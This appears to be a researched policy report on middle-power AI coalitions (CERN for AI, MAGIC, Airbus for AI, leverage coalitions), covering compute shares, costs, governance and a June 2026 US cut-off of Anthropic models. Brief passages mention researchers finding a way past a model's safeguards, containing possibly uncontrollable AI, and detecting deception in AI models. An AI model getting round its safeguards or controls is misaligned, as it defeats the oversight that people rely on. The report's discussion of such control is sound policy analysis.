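# Proposals for middle-power AI coalitions: CERN for AI, Airbus for AI and consortia

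## Why middle powers might pool their AI resources

A middle-power AI coalition is a group of states, other than the United States and China, that would combine money, computing power and researchers to build advanced AI or secure access to it. Proposals take different forms. A "CERN for AI" would be a publicly funded laboratory that several states share, like the European particle physics centre. MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium proposed in 2023, would hold a worldwide monopoly on developing advanced AI. An "Airbus for AI" would be a company or public-private lab in which several governments hold shares, and it would make models to compete with American and Chinese ones. Members of a leverage coalition would pool their chokepoints, which are supply-chain inputs that few firms or countries can provide. The usual example is the chip-making machines of the Dutch company ASML. The members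 would use these chokepoints to bargain for access to other countries' models, and the coalition would not build any of its own.

In this debate, a middle power is usually an advanced economy other than the United States or China. Some writers define the term by capability instead. A paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, uses it for nations that have strong institutions and industry but cannot develop frontier AI. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and compute is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run them.

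### Who holds the compute

Most proposals start from figures that appear in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo by 29 authors linked to Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and other institutions. According to the memo, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The US and Chinese figures come from the research organisation Epoch AI, which estimated where large clusters of AI chips were located as of May 2025.

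Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. The drop from the earlier 75% estimate doesn't show that the US lead is shrinking, because that estimate measures clusters, while Epoch's traces chips to their destination. The American share of new compute was 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the Epoch data.

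China's share of the world's AI computing power depends heavily on the unit. 何 reports that China has about 18% of the chips by number, but they are weaker. The forecasting project behind Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at 11.5% measured in gigawatts of power, but only about 5% measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. It puts Europe's share at roughly 5%, down from the 6–7% that analysts reported for early 2025.

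World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI (2026). At that rate, a country that bought no chips for a year would lose about 70% of its share. Counting compute by location also overstates how much of it middle powers control. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, including what they keep in other countries.

### The argument in four premises

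The case for pooling comes down to four claims:

1. Having the best models matters greatly to a state's economy and security.
2. A state cannot rely on access to American or Chinese models.
3. No middle power can build such models alone.
4. A group of middle powers could.

Abecassis and colleagues argue that a state for which the first three conditions hold must choose between dependency and weakness. If it adopts foreign systems, the supplier's government can restrict service, copy sensitive data or worsen the terms of trade. If it holds back to avoid that, it falls behind countries that use AI to speed up their industry, science and armed forces. Pooling offers a way out because countries can split the cost of training a model, which is the same for ten countries as for one, although the cost of running it still rises with the number of users. The Blueprint argues that the countries' combined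 chips, researchers and money would be enough.

An Airbus for AI needs all four claims. A leverage coalition can drop the last because it doesn't try to build a frontier model, but it must assume that cutting off access to the chokepoints its members control would hurt the United States enough to change US policy. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, the policy writer Anton Leicht explains why such a bloc might want more than ordinary trade ties: these suffice while AI remains mostly a civilian technology, and governments increasingly treat it as a security matter. What a CERN for AI needs depends on its purpose. A laboratory racing for the frontier needs all four claims, while one doing safety research needs little more than the claim that members can fund work together that they couldn't afford separately. MAGIC is instead a response to the danger of letting anyone develop advanced AI outside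 common control. No group of middle powers could impose that control on its own.

The least contested of the four claims is that no middle power can reach the frontier alone. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a September report from the Washington think tank Brookings, projects that five American companies will make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI. The EU's tender for up to seven "gigafactories", large AI computing centres, has a headline value of €30 billion, about a twentieth as much, and the EU still hopes to attract two-thirds of that from private investors. South Korea comes closest to a counterexample. Its science ministry counts eight notable Korean models in 2025, against 59 American and 35 Chinese, which is a good result given its far smaller resources. But Brookings judges that Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese ones.

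### The June 2026 cut-off

In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues warned that a supplier state might cut off foreign users. Seven months later, this happened to users of two models from the American developer Anthropic.

Anthropic had recently widened foreign access, announcing that governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries would get Mythos, its most advanced model (Winter-Levy et al., 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Carnegie Endowment). On 9 June it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, to defend computer systems.

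According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive on 12 June that suspended access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

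Fable went offline everywhere, though some accounts say it did so only abroad. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order covered only foreigners, but it took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) reported that the government's letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. The same day OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a few partners, about 20 according to press reports cited by The Stack. Winter-Levy writes that the government barred a public release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) instead describes a government request, and says the company complied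 but objected to such a process becoming the long-term default.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access returned on 1 July. The government later also dropped the limits on GPT-5.6.

This episode is weak evidence that Washington would withhold AI from its allies to extract concessions. The controls lasted less than three weeks, and Americans lost the models too. Washington imposed them because Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and no allied government had done anything to provoke the controls. Still, good relations with Washington did not protect allies. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same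 software flaws that had caused the alarm. So the threshold for a cut-off was low, at least by the developer's account, and foreign governments had no way to foresee it. The episode supports the claim that nobody can guarantee access, but it does not establish whether a long exclusion is likely.

Some analysts would respond to the risk by seeking closer ties with an AI superpower instead of building a rival model. Chatham House notes that aligning with one superpower spares a country the cost of developing its own systems but leaves it little room for manoeuvre if that superpower's priorities change. The research group Forethought suggests ways to make a cut-off more damaging to whoever imposes it, such as hosting data centres for the leading companies in return for guaranteed access, buying shares in those companies, and using so much AI that losing the customer would hurt them. These measures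 might make Washington slower to issue another order like June's, but they would not have exempted anyone from that order, which applied based on the user's nationality rather than the servers' location.

### How much the best models matter

Forethought also argues that access to frontier models may be enough, because most of the other inputs AI needs to create economic value lie outside the United States. If middle powers can keep using these models, much of the gain should go to them even if they don't own one. Whether they need their own model then depends on what happens when access fails and how good the substitutes are.

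Winter-Levy addresses that uncertainty with four scenarios, which differ in the speed of progress at the frontier and in the "frontier premium", meaning how far the best systems outperform models that anyone can get cheaply or for free. The scenarios are Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die and Adopt for Advantage.

Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large gap. A few companies build systems that others cannot copy, partly because they have learned to block distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. Large amounts of compute bring large gains, and export controls help the United States keep its lead in chips. Washington then has the motive and the means to ration the best systems, and Winter-Levy sees the June restrictions as the start of such rationing. The other three names seem to match the remaining combinations: Tiered Access for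 slower progress with a large gap, Transform or Die for fast progress that cheap models soon match, and Adopt for Advantage for slow progress with good substitutes everywhere.

Pooling resources to build a model is worthwhile only if the premium on frontier models is large. If it is small, the members would be spending billions to reproduce something they could download. Their chances of success also depend on how fast the frontier moves. Slow progress would give a late starter time to catch up, but the EU's first gigafactories are not due to operate until about mid-2028, and a fast-moving frontier may have moved on by the time such data centres open. A middle power most needs its own model when the premium is large and progress is fast, which is also when a joint developer is least likely to catch up. Winter-Levy suggests that in this case some middle powers may do best to secure a position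 in the supply chain that Washington cannot easily do without, and adds that such chokepoints are valuable in almost every other future too.

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones differ, even within the Oxford Blueprint, which puts the gap at three months in certain capabilities and, in a table of options, at more than six months overall. Abecassis and colleagues expect the gap to widen because, they argue, security agencies will press developers to stop releasing open models once those models become dangerous enough. That is plausible for American models, but the argument also depends on Chinese developers stopping at the same point, which is less obvious.

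### Enough capacity instead of parity

A Brookings report recommends that middle powers seek enough AI capacity, choice and bargaining power to keep dependence from becoming subordination, rather than try to achieve parity. One reason is that near-frontier open Chinese models cost almost nothing to obtain, which weakens the commercial case for building another general-purpose model. Under the report's approach, called "modular sovereignty", members would pool what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing centres and testing, while each kept control of its own applications.

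Brookings sees an opening in physical and industrial AI, such as systems for robots, factories, power grids and hospitals. American platforms are less entrenched there, and Europe, Japan and South Korea have the machines and the operating data. But China accounted for 54% of the world's industrial-robot installations in 2024, so competing on price would fail. Brookings proposes concentrating on critical systems such as water, rail and telecommunications, where regulators may reject Chinese controllers regardless of price. Governments could create the market through their own purchasing. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, and binding commitments to spend part of that on the coalition's products would give suppliers revenue they could borrow against.

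The report's suggested starting point is Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors that is developing models for robotics. Noetra also illustrates the limits of this kind of sovereignty, because its planned cluster will run on some 27,500 Nvidia chips and so remain exposed to American export rules. Brookings estimates that a credible effort towards even this lower aim would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and concedes that existing European and national instruments could provide only tens of billions.

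Washington might object even to this. Japan, South Korea and the EU have all joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Under a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026, recipients could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target is a Chinese-led organisation, and the department may never have sent the letter, but the wording could also cover a middle-power coalition. Brookings advises middle powers not to use their lithography machines and memory chips to apply pressure, since that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. A leverage coalition would use them that way, so Brookings and Winter-Levy disagree about whether a chokepoint deters best when countries explicitly threaten to use it or when they rely on everyone already knowing it exists.

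The four designs compare as follows.

| Design | Who belongs | What it produces | May rivals continue? | Must the US take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | Several states sharing a public laboratory | Research and models | Yes | No |
| MAGIC | States worldwide, including the US and China | Advanced AI, as sole developer | No | Yes |
| Airbus for AI | Several middle powers, with private firms | Models that compete with American and Chinese ones | Yes | No |
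| Leverage coalition | Middle powers that hold chokepoints | Agreements on access, but no model | Yes | Not as a member, but it must agree to the bargain |

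## A shared public laboratory: CERN for AI and the MAGIC consortium

In 1953, twelve European states signed the convention that created CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its members fund it roughly in proportion to their national income, and its budget is well over a billion Swiss francs a year. Each member has one vote on the council, which approves the budget and appoints the director-general. The convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results.

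A "CERN for AI" may mean a laboratory that operates alongside OpenAI, Google and other developers or, as in the MAGIC proposal, the only permitted laboratory.

The ambiguity has made the idea easy to endorse. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a European AI Research Council where the EU could "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who supports a CERN for AI, admitted that the idea lacked a detailed plan. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, has published two reports that try to supply such a plan, and Brundage commented on the second.

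### A laboratory among others

CFG's first report, *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), advises the EU not to compete with American developers by using the same method, because those companies have more experience, better infrastructure and years of unpublished know-how. The laboratory would instead run three to ten programmes on neglected routes to trustworthy AI. One candidate is AI whose designers can prove mathematically that it stays within set limits. Another is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what goes on inside a trained model. Juijn and colleagues argue that companies mostly copy one another, so if their shared approach can't produce trustworthy systems, they will all fail.

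Although the research aim sounds modest, Juijn and colleagues want 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips. They reason that any approach that works will have to be scaled up, that chips attract good researchers, and that running several programmes in parallel takes more chips than running one. They put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, and their breakdown comes to €31.5 billion.

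| Item | Cost over three years | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Superchips | €13 billion | €65,000 each |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion | 28% on top of the chip price within racks, 15% between them |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
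| Other operations | €1 billion | Maintenance and administration |

Two of these lines don't quite follow from their assumptions. Energy should come to about €0.9 billion and the connections to about €5.6 billion, though the two errors cancel out. The age of the estimate matters more. The 200,000 superchips were supposed to put Europe level with the leading companies by 2026. At the 3.3-fold annual growth that Stanford HAI reports, the world's AI compute has grown about elevenfold since the estimate. Chips have also become better value, so matching the leading companies would not cost eleven times as much, but it would now cost more than €35 billion.

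All the researchers would work in one hub, in a city where they would want to live. The chips would go to between one and five campuses with plenty of space and reliable power. Chips that train a model together must exchange data constantly, and spreading them across every member state would slow this too much. The plan makes engineering sense but would be politically difficult, since 27 governments would be paying for at most six sites. The EU has tended to spread its resources more widely. Juijn and colleagues point to ALT-EDIC, a programme in which 16 member states share less than €100 million to train language models in their own languages.

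The plan sets security levels using a scale from the American research organisation RAND. It runs from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the most capable states even when they make theft a top priority. Most of the work would be open, at SL1 or SL2. Dangerous models and security research would be at SL3 or SL4, which is enough against criminal gangs and most routine operations by state agencies. If the laboratory succeeded, it would become a target that needs SL5, and the plan allows for raising the upper tier later.

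How much model development the laboratory does would depend on the open models available from others. If open models keep up with the frontier, the laboratory should build on them rather than duplicate the work. If governments restrict the release of open models because they have become too dangerous, the laboratory should train its own closed models. Near-frontier open models exist in 2026, but the strongest are Chinese, which is awkward for an institution whose purpose is trustworthiness.

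The laboratory would be hard to fund. Juijn and colleagues call it unrealistic to take such a sum from the existing EU budget, and they expect new EU revenue sources to come too late. That leaves joint borrowing, as in the COVID-19 pandemic, or contributions from the Commission, governments and companies. Borrowing would mean designing the laboratory to pay for itself. This conflicts with running a portfolio of long shots, because lenders want steady revenue and most of these projects would produce none.

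*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes spending at least a quarter of the laboratory's computing and staff budget on basic research into reliability and interpretability, to protect high-risk projects. The whole portfolio would count as a success even if only a tenth of the programmes met their goals, provided that those had large effects. The rest of the budget, up to three-quarters, could go to applications, hardware and scaling up models. The laboratory would therefore be more than a safety institute, and whether it is worth having depends on whether Europe can build competitive systems.

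The second report also fills in the governance:

- **Research structure.** The model is ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA, whose programme directors choose projects and pay outside teams to carry them out. The laboratory would add permanent teams of its own, partly for sensitive work.
- **Control.** Member countries would have the final say through a board of representatives. Two boards of independent experts would advise in public, one on whether the work still fits the mission and one on scaling and deploying models.
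- **Membership.** In 2024 CFG wanted a European project that others could join later. By 2025 it was proposing Britain, Switzerland and Canada as possible founders, with tiers of membership to protect sensitive technology.
- **Legal form.** CFG recommends a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU can set up with outside partners to run research programmes. Article 187 of the TFEU, one of the EU's two main treaties, provides for such bodies.

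A Joint Undertaking is the practical legal choice because EU ministers can create one by qualified majority, whereas a new CERN-style convention would need ratification in every member state. The drawback is that non-EU countries would be guests in an EU body. Petropoulos and colleagues do not include Japan and South Korea, which any broad middle-power coalition would want, among the founders they name.

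### The only permitted laboratory

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, fear that companies will lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They argue that inspecting a finished model would come too late, because dangerous abilities can appear during training. They would therefore put all advanced training in one facility and ban it everywhere else.

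The ban would restrict training compute, which is easier to detect than data or algorithms. Training runs above one threshold would need national oversight, and runs above a higher limit would be illegal outside MAGIC. Governments would require cloud companies to refuse any run above that limit and would check on one another's enforcement. Later they would track the chips themselves. As better algorithms let developers do more with less compute, MAGIC would lower the limit.

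The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). By Juijn and colleagues' figures, training GPT-4 took about 10²⁵, so the limit was about a tenth of what a model already on the market had used. The limit would also rule out the other kind of CERN for AI, because CFG's 400,000 chips, working together at 40% of their rated speed, would reach it in less than an hour.

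Inside the facility, researchers would begin with models at the level of GPT-4 and try to make them safer and easier to understand. They would move to more capable models only after proving the current ones safe. If they could not, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The computers would not be connected to the internet. Staff would have their backgrounds checked and their private lives monitored, and could go to prison for breaking a non-disclosure agreement. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a single secretive laboratory might slow safety research, and would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories.

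Any country could join, and members would share the benefits. The first benefits would probably be scientific results, such as medical advances from specialised AI, which cost almost nothing to share. Most members would not see the research itself. In effect, they would give up developing advanced AI themselves in exchange for a share of the benefits and a safer world.

The paper sets aside whether governments would agree to this. It only sketches how the process might begin, with the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced AI development each imposing a moratorium and later turning these into a treaty. Middle powers cannot take that first step themselves because the United States and China together hold between 82% and 90% of the world's AI compute, according to estimates from Oxford and Epoch AI. A moratorium by everyone else would cover only the rest, some of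 which American companies own.

Middle powers have one of the enforcement tools that Hausenloy and colleagues propose, which is control over exports of chip-making equipment. The Netherlands and Japan could slow the supply of new chips by withholding this equipment from both superpowers, but training would continue on the chips already in American and Chinese data centres. Middle powers could draft the treaty or host the laboratory, which the paper suggests putting somewhere like Singapore, but they could not create the monopoly.

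Even if Washington and Beijing agreed, an exempt laboratory might be as dangerous as any other. The reason for a cap is that nobody, including an international body, knows how to keep much more capable systems under control. Guards and an isolated network may not contain a dangerous system trained above the limit, and if such training is harmless, governments will want exemptions for their own important projects. A ban without exceptions is also easier to defend in public than one that exempts a supposedly more responsible group.

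The proposal comes closest to answering this objection with its rule that MAGIC may expand only after proving its existing systems safe. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that repeats the proposal, adds that a global cap would let the laboratory do its research without being drawn into a race. Both points have some force, since haste is a large part of the danger. But neither provides the proof of safety that the rule requires, and Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence so far for safer designs. If MAGIC applied the rule strictly, it might never build anything more capable than GPT-4, and the scheme would amount to a moratorium plus a research institute. The objection would apply in full if member states that had joined for the economic benefits pressed MAGIC to relax the rule.

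Researchers at Forethought, including the philosopher William MacAskill, have looked for a design that the United States might accept. One of their models is Intelsat, the international organisation that governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Votes were proportional to investment, and the American shareholder began with about 60%. The United States therefore gave up much less control than it would under CERN's rule of one vote per country, and its allies got a stake in a technology they could not have built alone. The American share fell as other countries invested more.

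An Intelsat for AGI is more plausible than MAGIC because it needs only one superpower to agree, but it also achieves less. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and organised its own satellite network, and China could do the same with AI. Middle powers would be minority shareholders in an American-led project. That might have given them some warning before an order like the one in June 2026, but not a veto.

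### How far the comparison with CERN holds

Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN as a precedent for exclusivity because it controls accelerators that nobody else has. But CERN has this monopoly because the accelerators are so expensive to build. No treaty stops anyone from building a rival machine, and the United States began a larger one in Texas before Congress cancelled it in 1993. MAGIC would need a ban on rival projects, and CERN has never had to enforce one.

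CFG's laboratory is closer to CERN, because states would join voluntarily and rivals could carry on. The main difficulty is that it would produce frontier models, which are valuable largely because others lack them. Their owners have reason to keep them secret, so the members would have to decide who may see the secrets, who may sell access and who may use the models for defence. Under its convention, CERN's council avoids most of these arguments, and its members can share everything because discoveries in basic physics have little immediate commercial or military value.

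An AI laboratory that published everything could expect most of the economic gains to go to other countries, as happened with the web. Juijn and colleagues present the web, which Tim Berners-Lee invented at CERN, as proof of what a CERN can do for an economy. But in the same report they complain that the gains from the internet went mostly to other parts of the world. CERN had given the web away, and American companies benefited most.

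A shared AI laboratory would need to make decisions faster than CERN does. CERN's council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, the machine started up in 2008, and CERN plans to use it into the 2040s. Slow decisions do little harm when nobody else is building the same instrument. But open AI models trail the best closed ones by months, so a laboratory that took a year to agree on its next training run could find a better model available for free. CERN also never had to outbid Google for physicists. CFG's average of €500,000 per employee is generous for a public body, but Google DeepMind has offered its best researchers millions in shares.

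CFG has partly conceded the point by taking its research structure from ARPA, but it keeps CERN's model of pooled funding under the members' control. This model suits safety research quite well, because a government that pays for a better way to detect deception in AI models benefits when its rivals adopt it too. Openness has limits even in safety research. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that a technique for getting the same ability from a smaller model could also make the largest models more powerful.

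### What governments have started

Europe now has a small version of the first kind of laboratory. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris. According to the French presidency's press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), it will be an open, non-profit research laboratory. It is meant to do research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs more computing power than universities have. The release also mentions going beyond large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. This is close to CFG's advice not to compete with American companies where they are strongest. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

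The Élysée puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion. It also announces €800 million over five years from private partners, including AMD, the American chip designer, and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns Lidl. Press reports count the €800 million as part of the €1 billion, which would mean that companies are providing most of the money. The private funding averages €160 million a year, while spending under CFG's plan would be about €10.5 billion a year.

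The governments' main contribution is computing time. They plan to give EFAI 100 million GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour) a year for five years, which equals about 11,400 chips running nonstop. CFG wanted 400,000 chips, and Noetra, the Japanese robotics venture, plans for 27,500. Juijn and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's training cluster was equivalent to only 2,000 to 5,000 chips of the generation new in 2024, so EFAI could certainly run serious experiments, but it could not train a model to rival the best of 2026. The hours will also come from public machines, presumably in several countries, so researchers may not be able to use them all for one large training run.

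EFAI would therefore do nothing in the near term to remedy another American cut-off. It is better understood as a bet that some other approach to AI will matter, and as an attempt to keep researchers in Europe. A billion euros is a reasonable starting budget for those aims, though it would have to grow quickly if one of the ideas worked.

EFAI is to become a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) rather than take the legal form that CFG recommended. Three or more EU states can form an EDIC with the Commission's approval. The Commission has promised to speed up that approval, so the seven governments launched the initiative before its legal body existed. ALT-EDIC, the language-model programme that CFG criticised for its tiny budget, has the same form.

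Joint Undertakings can take in distant partners. Canada joined EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking through which the EU and other states buy and run supercomputers, at a summit in Montréal on 30 October 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026). Canadian researchers and start-ups can now use Jupiter, in Germany, and the other supercomputers that the EU helped to pay for. This gives Canada computing time but no share in a common AI model. Even together, Europe and Canada still do not match the giant data centres in the United States, as Loupia (2026) points out in *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*.

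## A jointly owned developer: Airbus for AI

In the 1960s Boeing and McDonnell Douglas dominated the airliner market outside the Soviet bloc, and no European manufacturer was big enough to compete with them. France and West Germany founded Airbus in 1970 to compete together, and Spain and Britain joined later in the decade. Each country's industry kept part of the work. According to *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), France handled avionics and final assembly, Germany the fuselage, Britain the wings and Spain the tail.

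The governments lent Airbus much of the cost of developing each new aircraft, and Airbus repaid them out of sales, so taxpayers bore much of the loss if an aircraft sold badly. Commercial banks would not have offered such terms, and the World Trade Organization eventually ruled that some of the loans broke its subsidy rules. In 2019 it allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year in retaliation. Success also took a long time. The first Airbus, the A300, entered service in 1974, and the company did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003.

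A developer modelled on Airbus would have to make products that customers choose over American ones, and its backers would get their money back only if those products sold. CERN, by contrast, is funded by its members and doesn't depend on sales. Tan and colleagues think publicly funded AI labs suffer because they don't have to compete for customers. Such labs have some of the world's most powerful computers, but they know little about developing products and cannot raise risk capital, so hardly anyone uses their models. The models also tend to be small. OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* describes one EU research consortium's output as a model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a training run for one with 32 billion.

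### A company made of national champions

In a paper published by the Public AI group in August 2025, Tan and colleagues attribute the weakness of middle-power AI to three failures. First, private firms have too little incentive to train frontier models, because the leaders' scale makes it hard to win customers. In mid-2025 the chatbot of the French developer Mistral had less than 4% of the market in France, while ChatGPT had about 80% worldwide. Second, if public support helps a local firm grow, a foreign company may buy it. AMD, now one of EFAI's backers, bought Finland's Silo AI for $665 million in 2024, after Silo had used public supercomputers. Third, governments that build their own models duplicate one another's work and spend too little to matter, such as $30 million on a model.

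The remedy would be a "Public AI Company". Each country would contribute at least one organisation, which could be a private developer such as Mistral or Canada's Cohere, or a public laboratory. The members would share compute, jointly pre-train models (the costly first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text) and sell the results under one brand. Each national organisation would then adapt the models to its own language and run them in local data centres, much as national airlines buy and operate aircraft that Airbus builds.

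Unlike Airbus, the company would have no permanent national quotas for contributions. Tan and colleagues want to avoid the fate of Gaia-X, a European cloud project crippled by infighting, and they would set milestones and prepare a plan for closing the company if it failed to deliver. This makes commercial sense, but guaranteed work for national industry was a large part of what Airbus offered the governments that paid for it, and a finance ministry may be reluctant to fund a company that could move the work elsewhere.

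The company could start with ten people working for three months. They would use 100,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to fewer than 50 chips running continuously, at a cost of about $150,000. The team would build a product on existing open models to find out whether the laboratories can work together and whether anyone wants the product. The experiment would be useful, but it would reveal little about the harder task of training a leading model, which would cost $2 billion by the paper's estimate.

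Tan and Jacob Taylor, a fellow at Brookings, emphasise openness more in a Taipei Times essay. Their public-private laboratory would pre-train a family of freely available, open-source base models. Companies like Mistral and Cohere could then move up to 70% of their pre-training budgets to specialised models and distribution. The essay gives no calculation for that figure, and the companies could free up the money only if the joint models were at least as good as the ones they would have trained themselves.

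Offering models for free would also deprive the company of the kind of sales revenue Airbus used to repay its loans. To get around this, the Public AI paper suggests letting members run their part of the company as a regulated utility. A regulator would allow it a fixed return on its data centres, as with an electricity network, and would write the assets off over two or three years because they become outdated so quickly. This could keep the company solvent, but it would weaken the market test that was supposed to distinguish an Airbus from a CERN, since a utility with a guaranteed return can survive without winning many customers from OpenAI.

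The Fondation Concorde, a French think tank, had proposed an "AI Airbus" six months earlier, just before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Its version was European, whereas the Public AI paper also invites Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Szczepanski (2025), in *The Concorde Foundation proposes an AI Airbus*, writes that the foundation focused on using less energy, and she found the plan unimaginative. Efficient methods suit a region that is short of compute, but rivals with more chips can adopt them too.

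### Whether the resources add up

The Oxford Blueprint makes the most detailed case that a joint developer could reach the frontier. It cites Airbus as a precedent but leaves the legal form to the founding states. Its argument rests on compute, talent, data and a good choice of technical bets.

Abecassis and colleagues counted on public supercomputers such as Germany's Jupiter, with 24,000 chips, and on five EU gigafactories that would each have more than 100,000 chips by 2027. But the first gigafactory will not open until about mid-2028, and by their memo's projection the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion by then, up from $3 billion in 2025. At €30 billion for seven, the gigafactories would cost an average of about €4.3 billion (roughly $5 billion) each, a quarter as much as that cluster. Abecassis and colleagues suggest linking data centres across borders, but accept that concentrated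 compute will keep some advantage. Even with linked data centres, the gigafactories' private investors will presumably want to rent the chips to paying customers, and a joint developer would have to compete with those customers for chips.

The projection may also be too low. The memo mentions a forecast of clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028 and says members would probably have to invest significantly more to keep up.

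European ambitions have since grown. In November 2026, EUbusiness reported that the EU's special envoy for industrial AI had proposed raising Europe's share of world computing capacity to 15% by 2030. If the world's AI compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, Europe will need about 120 times as much in late 2030 as in late 2026 to keep its present 5% share, and more than 350 times as much to reach 15%. The Oxford memo gives China the same 15% share, and Chinese developers are still some months behind the American leaders. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), completed by independent experts in September, concentrates on guaranteed access to foreign models because of cost, although it also covers a European frontier project.

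The memo's evidence on talent is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues took the hundred most-cited people under the label "machine learning" on Google Scholar in October 2025 and counted everyone who met either condition. An Indian-born researcher who has spent twenty years in California therefore counts, even if India never joins the partnership and the researcher doesn't want to leave. The memo does not give the number who already work in likely member states, which would be a better guide to whom the partnership could recruit. Citations also favour people with long careers who publish their work, while companies keep secret much of the practical knowledge of how to train a frontier model.

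The figure does show that the American lead depends heavily on immigrants, some of whom might return. Abecassis and colleagues expect good salaries, plenty of compute and a more responsible mission to attract them. But the partnership would need the money and chips before it could make that offer. The memo notes that Meta seems to have struggled to reach the frontier, despite abundant compute, because it lacked enough leading researchers.

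The claim about pooling data is more modest. Most training data is already public, and the expensive part is paying experts to label examples and check answers. Countries could share that cost, and some could contribute health or industrial records that American developers cannot get. Pooling would help most with specialised products. For a general model, it would mainly make the data cheaper, since the leading companies can also pay for expert labelling.

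The partnership's technical bets have to make up for its shortage of compute. Abecassis and colleagues think that progress in reasoning, for example, may require new algorithms rather than more chips. They point to Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which came close to the frontier with less money. The partnership would fund many small experiments and a few large training runs. This is a reasonable research strategy, but neither Mistral nor DeepSeek overtook the leaders, and a breakthrough would give the members a lasting advantage only if they could keep it secret.

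If the bets fail, the partnership will be left "fast-following", or copying frontier advances from behind, which the memo warns against. The leaders would earn more and reinvest it, businesses in member countries would work with inferior tools, and governments would have to keep paying subsidies. Abecassis and colleagues reply that even an unsuccessful partnership would leave behind trained people, datasets and infrastructure. But they also say that only models competitive with the frontier would reduce members' dependence, so these benefits would not achieve the main purpose.

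### Selling models and selling aircraft

Boeing's 747 cost $1–2 billion to develop in the 1960s, which Tan and colleagues put at $10–20 billion in today's money. A leading AI cluster in 2028 may cost about the same. But Boeing built 747s for more than fifty years, while a new AI model can be out of date within months. The Oxford memo projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028. If customers used the resulting model for one year, the developer would have to earn back that sum within the year, on top of the cost of running the model. The developer could still use the data centre to train the next model or two.

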